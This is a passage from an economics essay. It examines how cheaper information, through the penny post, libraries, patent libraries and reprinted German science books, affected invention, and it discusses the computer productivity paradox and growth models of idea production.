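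A later reform comes closer to isolating the effect of the mail itself. From the 1880s, new rules shielded post office staff in some American cities from political interference. Aneja and Xu (2022), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, found that these offices made fewer delivery errors and handled more mail, and that inventors and businesses in different cities patented together more often. Hanlon and colleagues report a similar finding by Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb (2008), that engineering researchers at different universities collaborated more after their universities joined BITNET, an early computer network. More joint work doesn't necessarily mean more inventions, though, since two people who write one paper together might otherwise have written one each.

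The link between letters and invention may go back further. *The Rise of the Knowledge Economy* (Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2026) finds that correspondence about useful knowledge increased after England opened its postal network to the public in 1635.

### Public libraries and patent libraries

Between 1883 and 1919 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 public libraries in American towns. Towns that wanted a library probably differed from those that didn't, so *‘Novel’ Ideas* (Berkes and Nencka, 2019) compares the towns that built one with towns that applied for a grant and won preliminary approval but then turned Carnegie's offer down. A later version of the study, *Knowledge Access*, estimates that patenting in towns with a new library rose by 7–11% over the next 20 years.

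The comparison is good but not perfect, because a town that turned down a library may have been short of money or had leaders who cared less about education, and either could have held back invention later. A library is also a place to meet people, and *Knowledge Access* finds support both for the idea that readers learned from scientific books and for the idea that they learned from each other.

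Patent libraries give a narrower test. A patent describes how an invention works, but before the internet most inventors had no easy way to read other people's patents. After 1975 the US patent office expanded a network of libraries that held copies. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) found that local patenting rose by 8–20% after a patent library opened, compared with similar regions. Inventors also took up more ideas from outside their own region, and according to the journal's summary, the effect was strongest in technologies where patents are more informative. Inventors were therefore probably learning from the documents, not just getting help with their paperwork.

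An earlier version, by Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018), found that the effect ended once the internet arrived. The simplest explanation is that inventors everywhere could then read patents online, so a nearby library no longer gave an advantage. If so, the internet could have raised invention in the rest of the country by a similar amount, but a comparison between regions would not show it.

### German science in two world wars

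The First World War cut scientists off from work they had relied on. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers. In *International Knowledge Flows*, an early version of their research, Iaria and Waldinger (2015) estimated that the boycott roughly doubled the existing tendency to cite enemy countries' papers less. They attributed this to lost access, not hostility towards enemy authors.

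Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on the best research from home. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that led to Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. According to LSE's summary of the study, the output of American biochemists fell by 33% relative to that of American biologists. The very best work seems to have mattered most, as Schwarz and co-authors report that output fell twice as much for scientists who relied on the top 1% of research as for those who relied on the top 3%.

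The war may have affected biochemists and biologists differently for other reasons, such as military demand for chemists. Losing access also differs from gaining it, because a biochemist who has built a career on German papers may lose more when they stop arriving than a newcomer gains from first receiving them.

The Second World War produced the opposite experiment. In 1942 the US government began seizing German-owned copyrights and letting American publishers reprint German science books. The average book's price fell by 25%, and one handbook of laboratory methods went from $128 to $84.50. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) studied 334 of these books, all in chemistry or mathematics. It compared citations by authors writing in English with those by authors writing in other languages, who did not benefit directly. It also compared the German books with Swiss ones,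 whose copyrights the US government could not seize because Switzerland was neutral. Together, the comparisons imply that citations in English rose by 67%.

By 1956 both rich and poor libraries had the reprints, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Citations increased most within 25 miles of a library with a copy. The effect was larger in mathematics than in chemistry. Biasi and Moser explain this by the equipment each subject needs, since a chemist with a new book may still need a laboratory to start work.

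Citations to the cheap German books rose by 67%, but researchers who cited them might otherwise have cited different books, so scientific output need not have risen as much. The same doubt applies to the 15% rise in patents that drew on the books. Doctorates in mathematics are a better measure of new research, and after the programme, universities near the reprints produced 2.2 times more of them a year than universities further away. But American universities were expanding after the war, and the fastest-growing ones may have bought the most reprints, so their growth could explain some of the difference.

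### How large the effects are

| Change in access | Study | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Penny post: access improves by one standard deviation more than elsewhere | Hanlon and colleagues | 2–3% more patents, or 8–12% on the proportional reading |
| One more post office in an average American county | Acemoglu and colleagues | About 1% more patents |
| Carnegie library | *Knowledge Access* | 7–11% more patents |
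| Patent library | Furman and colleagues | 8–20% more patents |
| German books 25% cheaper | Biasi and Moser | 67% more citations to the books, 15% more patents using them |
| Wartime loss of foreign research | LSE | 33% less output from American biochemists, relative to biologists |

The largest estimates are for people or books that depended directly on the change. Where researchers counted all patents in a town or region, the gains were mostly around a tenth or less. A typical inventor also needs money, materials and skilled help, which a library doesn't provide.

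All these studies measure the number of patents, papers or citations over a given period, not how fast that number grows, so the effect they found is a level effect on invention. Even so, a permanent rise in the number of inventions a year could make output grow faster, because each invention adds to what the economy can produce. How long the faster growth lasts depends on whether earlier inventions make new ones easier or harder to find.

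### From local patents to national growth

Suppose that cheaper information raises a country's number of inventions by 10%, and that productivity growth rises in proportion. In Bouscasse and colleagues' main estimate, English productivity grew by about 0.5% a year after 1810, so it would instead have grown by 0.55%. After 50 years the country would be about 2.5% more productive than otherwise. The extra 0.05 percentage points a year is more than ten times the direct saving that Clark calculated for printing, but doubling the growth rate would take about seven such gains, compounded.

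The national gain could easily be smaller than 10%. If towns with a Carnegie library made a third of all American patents, a gain of 7–11% in those towns would add only 2–4% to the national total. Some of the extra patents may also have come from other towns, if libraries attracted inventors as printing cities may have attracted migrants.

The effect on national invention could also be larger than the studies' estimates. An inventor's ideas can help people in towns without a library invent more. That raises the national total but narrows the gap between towns, so the measured effect would be smaller.

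Every British town got cheap post at the same time, so a comparison between towns misses any gain they all shared, as it does with printing. Patents in an average town outside London rose by about 80% between the 1830s and the 1840s, on the proportional reading of Hanlon and colleagues' results. Nobody knows how much of this was due to the post, because railways were also spreading and court decisions in the 1830s had made patents more attractive to hold.

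If the penny post caused the entire 80% increase in patents, and the extra patents were as valuable as the earlier ones, productivity growth would have risen from 0.5% a year to 0.9%. This is a rough upper limit on the penny post's effect. Bouscasse and colleagues did not test for a change around 1840, so their estimates cannot rule out such a rise.

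## Computers and the productivity paradox

Like libraries and cheap post, computers helped people find out what others knew, but they could also do some of their work for them. They cut the cost of calculation by far more than printing had cut the cost of copying, and they spread when governments were publishing regular figures on output. This made them the information technology most likely to raise the growth rate visibly. Yet American productivity growth fell in the years when firms began to buy computers in large numbers.

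In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow, who pioneered the standard method of measuring technical progress, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists have argued about this productivity paradox ever since, through faster growth from about 1995 to 2004 and the slowdown that followed.

### How cheap computing became

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 calculating devices with a person working by hand. That person might take 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. In a 1909 test by an adding-machine company, a clerk with a machine was about six times as fast as one without. Until the 1940s productivity in calculation grew by perhaps 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy.

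Progress in computing sped up abruptly around 1944. Converted from logarithms, Nordhaus's estimates show the cost of a computation falling by about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 47% a year after that. In the 1980s, when Solow was writing, a calculation on a typical machine cost about a ten-millionth as much as one done by hand. By 2006 the cost had fallen by a factor of seven trillion. These figures measure the cost of a calculation, not its value, and Nordhaus warns that the speed tests behind them don't weight tasks by economic importance.

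In one sample, the share of businesses investing in computers rose from about 40% in 1977 to more than 80% by the late 1990s, according to The New York Review of Books. But Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reports that American labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 and by only 1.1% a year afterwards. Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. Most other industrial economies slowed down too.

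These facts raise two questions: why all the investment in computers did not raise growth, and why growth fell after 1973. Triplett quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem" and suspected that something had happened to science and inventiveness. The four classic explanations of the paradox mostly concern the missing gains from computers, so even if they are right, they may not explain why growth slowed.

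### Too small a share of the economy

The simplest explanation is that there were not enough computers to matter. In growth accounting, the contribution of computers to output growth is

computers' share of income × growth in the stock of computers.

*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) estimates that American firms' stock of computer hardware grew by 17.5% a year in the early 1990s, after adjusting for quality. But hardware earned only 1.4% of business income, so it added about 0.25 percentage points a year to growth. Triplett describes earlier work in which Oliner and Sichel also tried assuming that computers earned unusually high returns. That raised their estimate of computers' contribution to growth in the 1980s from 0.2 points to only 0.3 or 0.4.

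Nobody can directly observe what a computer earns, so Oliner and Sichel assumed that firms invest until every kind of capital brings the same net return, which was about 4% in 1997. A personal computer also lost about 30% of its value that year through depreciation, and another 34% because new machines were getting cheaper. To be worth buying, it had to earn 68% of its price in a year, mostly to make up for its loss of value.

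This method assumes that firms chose their computers sensibly, but not all of them did. Triplett cites a 1998 newspaper report that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion. If firms bought too many computers, the true contribution was even smaller than the method estimates.

The small share is a good explanation of why computers added little to labour productivity. It is less helpful for TFP, which already accounts for the machines workers use. Buying more computers raises TFP only if firms get more from them than they paid, so a small stock of computers cannot explain why TFP growth had fallen almost to zero.

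### Output that the statistics missed

Griliches pointed out in 1994 that more than 70% of private computer investment was in trade, finance, insurance, property and other services, where output is hard to measure. If a bank uses computers to serve its customers better at no extra charge, its measured output may not change.

Cash machines show why the missing output is hard to estimate. A withdrawal from a machine cost a bank about half as much as one from a human cashier, but customers made about twice as many withdrawals and took out less each time. The bank saved almost nothing, so any gain had to come from convenience, which customers did not pay for. That convenience had limits, and one large bank quickly lost customers when it tried to keep them away from its cashiers.

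Better statistics do not necessarily show faster growth. Triplett cites a study of American banks that found their total factor productivity fell while the official measure of their labour productivity rose sharply.

Errors in measuring prices probably hid some growth, because overstating inflation means understating growth. The Boskin Commission, which reviewed American price statistics, estimated that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, with about 0.4 points coming from services. But labour productivity growth had fallen by 1.8 points, so even if all the errors in services had begun in 1973, they would explain less than a quarter of the fall. Triplett found little evidence that measurement had become worse, and noted that any deterioration would have been gradual, while the slowdown was abrupt. He concluded that poor measurement might hide part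 of what computers contributed but could not resolve the paradox.

### Waiting for firms to reorganise

The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that computers needed more time to raise productivity. Electric motors had little effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. Even then, electricity drove only slightly more than half of factory machinery. Owners did not want to scrap working mills, and the largest gains came when they could redesign the factory around the new motors. David expected offices and firms to take just as long to reorganise around computers.

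Triplett thought the comparison was misleading because electricity and computing prices had behaved differently. Electricity started to get cheaper only in its fourth decade, whereas official indexes show the price of computing power falling more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years. A factory with a good water wheel had reason to keep it, so electricity spread first to new uses and new places. Computer prices fell so fast that computers soon replaced calculating machines. Triplett argued that by the 1990s firms had already found the most valuable uses for computers, and that further price falls would mainly encourage less valuable ones.

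This objection is strongest for calculation itself. A company could replace its mechanical calculators in a year and still take decades to change how it ordered goods, managed stock or divided work between departments. David's argument depends on these slower changes, which cheap computers do not speed up.

Reorganisation may also reduce output while it is under way, an effect economists now call the productivity J-curve. Michael Kiley included these losses in growth accounting in 1999 and estimated that computers had lowered American growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year since the mid-1970s. In his model, computers would add about half a point a year once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel accepted that new systems have start-up costs but thought Kiley exaggerated them, because his model implies that firms would spend much less on training, support and maintenance once a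 system was established.

### Profits taken from competitors

A firm can also gain from computers without adding to total output, by taking customers or profits from another firm. Computers made far more stock market transactions possible, for example, but Bresnahan, Milgrom and Paul (1992) concluded that better information in the stock market mostly affected who received the gains. Field had similar doubts about the telegraph's use on stock exchanges.

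Competition for existing profits would explain why some studies found unusually high returns to computers in individual firms while national productivity hardly moved. A retailer with better sales data can double its profits at its rivals' expense, and a study of that retailer would find a high return on its computers. But there is no good estimate of how much computer use was of this kind. Stock control, payroll and engineering calculations save labour and materials, so competition for existing profits can hardly be the whole explanation.

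### The burst of 1995 to 2004

The gains became visible in the second half of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel later estimated that labour productivity growth in American business rose from 1.53% a year in 1991–95 to 2.57% in 1996–99. They distinguished between the gains from making computers and the gains from using them. A chip factory that makes better chips from the same labour and materials raises TFP directly, while a firm that buys computers mainly raises its labour productivity.

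The table shows where TFP growth came from, in percentage points a year.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making computers | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Making semiconductor chips | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| All other business | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Total TFP growth | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1.16 |

Computer and chip makers accounted for more than half of total factor productivity (TFP) growth in 1996–99, although computers made up only 1.6% of business output. By a similar calculation, English printing added about 0.003 percentage points a year to national productivity growth, and cotton added 0.18 during the Industrial Revolution. For a few years, the two small computer and chip industries added over three times as much as cotton had, but cotton kept up its contribution for decades.

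Oliner and Sichel inferred chip makers' TFP from prices. If chips get much cheaper while labour and materials cost the same, the makers must be producing more from the same inputs, or they would go out of business. Prices can also fall because demand is weak, as it was in Asia and Latin America in 1997–98. But the profit margin of Intel, the largest chip maker, rose from an average of 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99, which suggests that its costs had fallen.

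The use of computers mattered as much as their production. The San Francisco Fed's summary of these results attributes 0.45 points of the 1.04-point rise in labour productivity growth to greater use of information technology, 0.37 to greater efficiency in producing it, and 0.30 to greater efficiency in the rest of business. Other influences subtracted 0.10. This supports the explanation that computers had little effect earlier because their share was small, since they began to matter once firms had a lot of them. In the late 1990s the stock of hardware grew by 36% a year, twice as fast as before, and its share of income was also rising.

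Robert Gordon, another specialist in productivity, thought that part of the speed-up came from the economic boom, since firms in a boom get more from the workers and machines they already have. After removing this effect, he put the lasting rise in productivity growth at 0.3 percentage points and attributed all of it to computer manufacturing. New official data raised his estimate to 0.5 points, which left 0.2 points for the economy outside computer manufacturing.

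In September 1996, official data put labour productivity growth between 1989 and 1995 at 0.89% a year, according to The FRED Blog (2026). A revision in 1999 and other statistical changes raised the estimates for the 1990s. Errors in the data therefore explain part of the paradox, but not most of it, because growth of about 1.5% a year in the early 1990s was still only half the rate before 1973.

The burst began a little over four decades after the first commercial computers, which closely matches David's timetable. The years after 2000 also support his account. Demand for information technology fell sharply, and the direct contributions to productivity growth from making and using it declined, yet productivity growth stayed high until about 2004. Firms may have been gaining from changes they had begun in the 1990s.

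Evidence from individual industries is less favourable. *Return of the Solow Paradox* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) compared American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. Output per worker grew much faster in industries that invested more in computers, but nearly all of the difference came from the industries that made computers. Among the others, heavy computer users gained at most a few percent in the late 1990s and had lost this advantage by 2009. Their output had also fallen, and their employment had fallen faster, whereas an industry with falling costs would normally expand. Most computers were in services, so the study could have missed larger gains there. But if reorganisation around computers was as powerful as David thought, it should have helped factories too.

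### A burst that fades

In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, the economist John Fernald found that the burst ended before the recession of 2007–09, so the recession cannot have caused the slowdown. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that produced information technology or used it intensively, not in housing or finance, as it should have been if the boom years had been a bubble. Fernald estimated that trend growth had returned to about its 1973–95 rate.

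A level effect produces this pattern. If computers raised annual productivity growth by one percentage point from 1995 to 2004, output per hour would have risen to about 9% above the old trend and stayed there. If growth had stayed one point higher, the gap would have reached about 22% by 2015.

People at the time could not tell which of the two they were seeing. In early 2000 Oliner and Sichel suspected that a sizable part of the extra growth would last for several more years, a reasonable guess from four years of data. Even with hindsight, the dates are slightly uncertain. Brookings' *The slowdown in manufacturing productivity growth* (2016) finds that growth in manufacturing labour productivity fell by more than two percentage points from 1995–2004 to 2005–15, but productivity figures vary so much that a difference this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

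Online shopping shows how a gain can end while the technology is still spreading. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of $135 billion for online sales in 1999 and assumed that selling online cut costs by 10%. The saving would have been about $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. It could grow as more sales moved online, but a shop that had already moved its sales online could not cut its costs by the same 10% again.

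Computing kept getting cheaper at a rapid rate after the burst in productivity growth ended, so a halt in computer progress does not explain the slowdown. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that once new types of chip and cloud computing are included, the cost of computation fell at its long-run pace until the mid-2010s, about a decade after productivity growth had slowed. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, likewise thinks that cloud computing, parallel processing and better software made up for slower progress in individual chips. Computing's boost to growth faded partly because computers' share of income fell along with their price.

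Growth has since picked up. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts trend growth in American labour productivity at 2.5% a year, compared with less than 2% between 2009 and 2019. If that lasts, it will rival the earlier burst. But it comes two decades after that burst ended, so it is weak evidence that the computers of the 1990s raised the growth rate permanently.

### Free services and hidden growth

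Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe the slowdown after 2004 as a return of Solow's paradox, in which impressive new technology coincides with disappointing productivity figures. Some economists replied that the growth had occurred but was not measured, because GDP mostly counts what people pay for, and search engines, online maps and social networks are free to use.

This defence has to explain a lot of missing output. American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year during the boom and 1.5% a year in the 2010s. Over ten years, that difference adds up to about 16% of output, or more than $3 trillion a year in an economy of $20 trillion. To account for the whole slowdown, free services would have to give every American, including children, nearly $10,000 of extra benefits a year. Those benefits would also have to be new, since a service people already enjoyed during the boom cannot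 explain why growth fell afterwards.

The best reply relies on consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. Someone who would pay $500 a year for online maps and gets them free has a surplus of $500 a year, none of which appears in GDP. Because a free service has no price, economists have to ask people how much money they would accept to give it up, or infer its value from their behavior. Some people might want a lot of money to give up search engines or email, so the total surplus could be very large.

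But GDP has always left out consumer surplus. Broadcast television was free to viewers too, and a family that bought its first refrigerator probably valued it at far more than its price. The surplus from new products can explain the slowdown only if it grew faster after 2004 than before. Triplett made the same point about the 1990s, when many people cited the number of new products as evidence of unmeasured growth. The average American grocery shop stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. More new products arrived after 1972, but the range only doubled, after quadrupling between 1948 and 1972.

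Kenneth Flamm (1997), as Triplett reports, valued the consumer surplus from cheaper chips at about 8% of annual GDP growth, or around 0.2 percentage points a year. Even if free internet services added another 0.2 points that the statistics missed entirely, they would account for less than a seventh of the 1.5-point slowdown.

Much of the benefit from free services also comes in people's spare time. Better entertainment at home makes people better off, so a measure of living standards should count it, but it does not mean that businesses are producing more per hour of work.

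Several studies, including one by Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and another by Syverson, used different methods and data to test more systematically whether measurement error explained the productivity slowdown. Brookings reports that they found it was not the main explanation. Free services probably account for some unmeasured growth, but far too little to offset the slowdown.

### What growth might have been without computers

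Computers may have kept productivity growth from falling further, and growth accounting gives a rough estimate of how much. In Oliner and Sichel's later figures for 1991–95, the use of information technology added 0.51 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, and making computers and chips added another 0.28. Without these contributions, growth would have been about 0.7% a year instead of 1.5%. On this estimate, information technology already accounted for about half of labour productivity growth while people were still asking where its effects were.

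Without computers, growth would have been lower by less than 0.8 points, because firms would have spent some of the money on other equipment and chip designers would have worked on something else. If these substitutes had replaced half of computers' contribution, growth would have been about 1.1% a year. Nobody knows the right fraction, because it depends on inventions that people never made.

Griliches's suspicion that invention was slowing makes this counterfactual more plausible. It also fits Jones's suggestion that great new ideas kept American growth at 2%.

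Some economists have argued that computers helped to cause the slowdown. Greenwood and Yorukoglu (1997) suggested that firms in the 1970s had to spend so long learning to use information technology that their productivity suffered. Other economists questioned whether the learning costs were large enough to have this effect, and showed that the result depends heavily on how one models learning. It is also hard to believe that the few computers of the 1970s did so much harm. By the early 1990s there were many more, and unless the costs of adopting them were as large as Kiley estimated, productivity growth would probably have been lower without them.

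## Why cheaper information can raise output without raising its growth rate

If cheap letters and libraries raised a country's rate of invention by a tenth, its productivity would grow faster for a while. Growth economists use a single equation to work out how long this would last, and when cheaper information raises the growth rate permanently rather than just the level of output.

### The idea production function

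The idea production function relates new ideas to research effort and to the stock of existing ideas:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ.

A is the stock of ideas. Nobody can count ideas, so economists measure them by their effect on output. If A is 10% higher, the same workers produce 10% more.

L is research effort, roughly the number of people looking for new ideas. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If two teams race to invent the same device, the slower one adds nothing, so twice as many researchers may find fewer than twice as many ideas. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they find if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5.

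The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder to find, which Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares to fishing in a pond. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as when calculus helped physicists. Both effects surely occur, and φ is the net result.

That leaves δ (delta), the productivity of research, which covers everything else that affects how many ideas a given group of researchers finds. Easier communication mostly affects δ. A mathematician who can read a German textbook at a nearby library loses less time than one who has to travel to Yale, and may find more ideas in a year. If a new technology lets every researcher find twice as many ideas, δ doubles.

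Cheaper information can also draw people into research, as printing may have done when Italian universities began to pay scientists more. That raises L instead of δ, but the effect is much the same, because the share of people who do research can't rise forever.

### From the equation to the growth rate

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of the stock of ideas:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^(1−φ).

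If φ is below 1, the bottom of the fraction gets larger as ideas accumulate, which lowers growth, while increases in research effort make the top larger, which raises it. When the top is growing faster than the bottom, A grows at an increasing rate, which makes the bottom grow faster too. Growth settles at the rate where the top and the bottom grow equally fast.

If research effort grows at a rate n, then L^λ grows at λn. A^(1−φ) grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

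long-run growth rate of A = λn ÷ (1 − φ).

This formula does not contain δ. A single rise in δ makes the numerator larger but does not make it grow faster afterwards.

The gain in output is still permanent. If δ doubles and growth eventually returns to its old rate, A^(1−φ) must be twice what it would have been, so A is higher by a factor of 2^(1/(1−φ)).

For example, suppose φ is −2 and λn is 4% a year. Long-run growth is then 4% ÷ 3, or 1.33% a year. If δ doubles overnight, growth jumps to 2.67%. The extra growth halves in about 10 years, and later halvings take longer, up to about 17 years each. In the end, A is 2^(1/3) = 1.26 times what it would have been without the doubling.

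The table shows this economy over a century. The last column shows an economy in which φ is 1 and research effort is constant. This second economy also grows by 1.33% a year until δ doubles.

| Years after δ doubles | Growth rate of A if φ = −2 | A as a multiple of its old path if φ = −2 | A as a multiple of its old path if φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.01% | 1.10 | 1.14 |
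| 25 | 1.63% | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| 50 | 1.43% | 1.23 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 1.35% | 1.26 | 3.79 |

The two economies are hard to tell apart after ten years, but not after a century.

By the same arithmetic, if libraries and letters permanently raised δ by 10% by improving access to information, A would end up only about 3% higher. Even if the penny post caused all of the 80% rise in British patents between the 1830s and the 1840s, the eventual gain in A would be 22%, and half of the extra growth would have disappeared within about 30 years. The extra growth fades more slowly here than in the example because English productivity was growing more slowly to begin with.

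Even with φ below 1, cheaper communication might raise growth permanently by raising λ, which, unlike δ, is in the formula for long-run growth. Researchers who hear that someone else has already solved a problem can drop it, which might reduce duplication and so raise λ. The studies of letters and libraries did not measure λ. The internet should have reduced duplication more than anything before it, but American growth was slower in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

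### Whether ideas get harder to find

The economist Paul Romer built the best-known model in which a single rise in δ permanently raises the growth rate. His 1990 paper in effect sets φ at 1, as do several other models from the same period. The bottom of the fraction then equals 1, so growth is δ × L^λ, and an invention that doubles δ also doubles the growth rate. This assumes that a 1% improvement takes the same effort however advanced technology already is.

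This also implies that more researchers should mean faster growth, but the number of researchers in the United States has risen enormously since the 1930s while TFP growth has been stable or falling.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looks for the same pattern in individual technologies, firms and industries. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate of 35% a year held steady for decades, but by the end of the period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If φ were 1, the extra researchers should have made chips improve about 18 times as fast.

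Figures like these also give an estimate of φ. When growth is steady, the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so with λ = 1

1 − φ = growth of research effort ÷ growth of A.

Chip research rose 18-fold over four decades, or about 7% a year. Dividing that by 35% gives a 1 − φ of 0.2, so φ is about 0.8 for chips. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) reports that 1 − φ is about 3 for the American economy as a whole, which gives the φ of −2 used in the worked example. For corn and soybeans, 1 − φ is around 6 or 7.

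The size of the gain depends heavily on these differences. Doubling δ eventually raises A by 10–12% at the values for corn and soybeans, by 26% at the value for the whole economy, and 32-fold at the value for chips. The effect on growth can also take extremely long to fade. Jones calculates that if the whole economy had the φ of chips and a long-run growth rate of 1%, a jump to 2% would take about 200 years to fade halfway. In theory this would still be a level effect, but historians could not distinguish it from a permanent change in growth. φ therefore has to be well below 1 to explain why growth returned to its old rate within decades.

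Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions Bloom and colleagues' use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. If each researcher adds the same absolute amount to productivity every year, the percentage gain shrinks as productivity rises, and it seems odd to say that ideas have become harder to find. This is the case where φ is 0 in the equation. The objection to the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper is fair, but cheaper information would still have only a level effect, because φ is below 1. The estimate of φ for the whole economy is below 0, so even constant absolute gains have required more and more research.

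The finding also doesn't show that progress has stopped. The blog Nintil points out that the paper mostly takes continued progress as given and examines how much research it requires. Nintil also reports that a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund (2020) found the same trend outside the United States. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* draws on other papers and also finds that improving a technology takes more and more research.

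A more serious problem is that nobody knows exactly how much research is done. Jones suspects that much of it goes unrecorded. Most recorded research is in manufacturing, which employs fewer than a tenth of American workers, and the work of starting a new kind of firm usually isn't counted. If unrecorded tinkering was more common in the past, research effort has grown more slowly than the figures suggest. If it actually grew 2% a year instead of 4%, while A grew 1.33%, φ would be −0.5 instead of −2, and doubling δ would eventually raise A by 59%.

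The method also assumes that δ stayed the same. If paperwork took up more of researchers' time, δ fell, and the estimate wrongly attributes the effect to ideas getting harder to find. Computers and the internet probably raised δ. If they raised it by 1% a year while research effort grew by 4%, φ is closer to −2.75, and ideas have been getting harder to find even faster than Bloom and colleagues estimated. Good evidence that computers helped researchers would therefore make it easier to explain why their effect on the growth rate later disappeared.

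### Learning from people who know more

In Jones's model, everyone can use an idea as soon as someone finds it. In reality they can't, which is largely why printing and the post mattered. *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (Lucas and Moll, 2014) models growth as coming entirely from the spread of knowledge.

Each person in their model has some level of productivity and divides time between working and looking for better methods. Looking means occasionally meeting someone at random. If the other person is more productive, the searcher copies the method, and otherwise nothing changes. Everyone is therefore as productive as the best person they have ever met. Growth in the long run is

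growth rate = θ × average number of meetings per year.

Here θ (theta) measures how many people are far more productive than the rest. Lucas and Moll use a value of 0.5, based on American earnings. At that value, the average person needs only one meeting every 25 years for growth of 2% a year. If a new technology made meetings twice as frequent, growth would double to 4% and stay there.

This works only because there is always someone better to learn from. The model assumes an inexhaustible stock of good ideas. Taken literally, this means that somebody already has every idea at the start. Lucas and Moll also describe a version in which new ideas arrive very rarely from outside, and argue that nobody could tell the two versions apart in the data. But if there were a best method and no new ones arrived, everyone would eventually learn it and growth would stop, and faster communication would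 only make this happen sooner. In an earlier model by Lucas (2009), younger workers learn from older ones on the job, which can also sustain growth.

The growth record since 1840 is hard to reconcile with the formula. The penny post, the telephone and the internet each multiplied contacts between people. If all these contacts counted as meetings, the growth rate should have risen severalfold.

A defender of the model can reply that most letters and telegrams contain news, orders or gossip, while a meeting in the model is a rare chance to see how someone else does a job better. Lucas and Moll also consider a version in which people can learn only from others whose knowledge is close to their own. For example, a farmer in 1627 could have bought Kepler's tables without getting better at astronomy or farming. These points are sensible, but they imply that cheap communication produces few useful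 meetings, which is close to saying that it has little effect on growth.

Alvarez, Buera and Lucas (2013) present a related model in *Idea Flows, Economic Growth, and Trade*. It assumes that people learn from those they do business or compete with, so imports bring them into contact with better foreign producers. In the model, shutting a country out of trade lowers its productivity growth, with large long-run effects, while trade costs too low to shut it out have only moderate effects. The Atlantic telegraph connected two countries that already exchanged ships, goods and newspapers, so under this model it would probably not change growth much.

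### When population follows technology

So far we have assumed that research effort grows at a rate that technology does not affect. That is reasonable for a modern economy, but much less so for the world in which people invented writing. Better farming fed more people, and more people meant more possible inventors. Kremer (1993) models this feedback loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and in his model a one-time rise in δ can raise growth permanently.

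Land is fixed, so, as Malthus argued, population grows until income is back at the level where births match deaths. If land earns a third of all output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, doubling technology allows population to rise eightfold. In the simplest version φ and λ are both 1, everyone is a potential inventor, and technology grows at a rate of δ × population. Population then grows three times as fast as technology:

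growth rate of population = 3 × δ × population.

A larger population therefore grows faster. Doubling δ doubles the growth rate at every population size, so population reaches any given size in half the time. World population took about 3,000 years to rise from 14 million in 3000 BCE to 170 million in 1 CE. If writing had doubled δ in 3000 BCE, population would have reached 170 million by about 1500 BCE.

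Kremer found that population growth rose roughly in proportion to population until the second half of the twentieth century, by about half a percentage point for every extra billion people. Dividing growth by population therefore gives a rough measure of δ, which should have jumped after the arrival of a great information technology. The population and growth figures in the table come from Kremer, and the last column is growth divided by population.

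| From | World population, millions | Growth per year | Percentage points of growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 0.07% | 9.9 |
| 3000 BCE | 14 | 0.07% | 4.7 |
| 2000 BCE | 27 | 0.06% | 2.3 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| 1400 | 350 | 0.19% | 0.6 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.5 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6 |

The last column falls by half after people began to write and hardly changes after printing. So in the simple model, neither invention made research visibly more productive. But the model also implies that δ fell by a factor of about 30 between 4000 BCE and 1 CE, which is very hard to believe. The model fits recent centuries much better than ancient ones.

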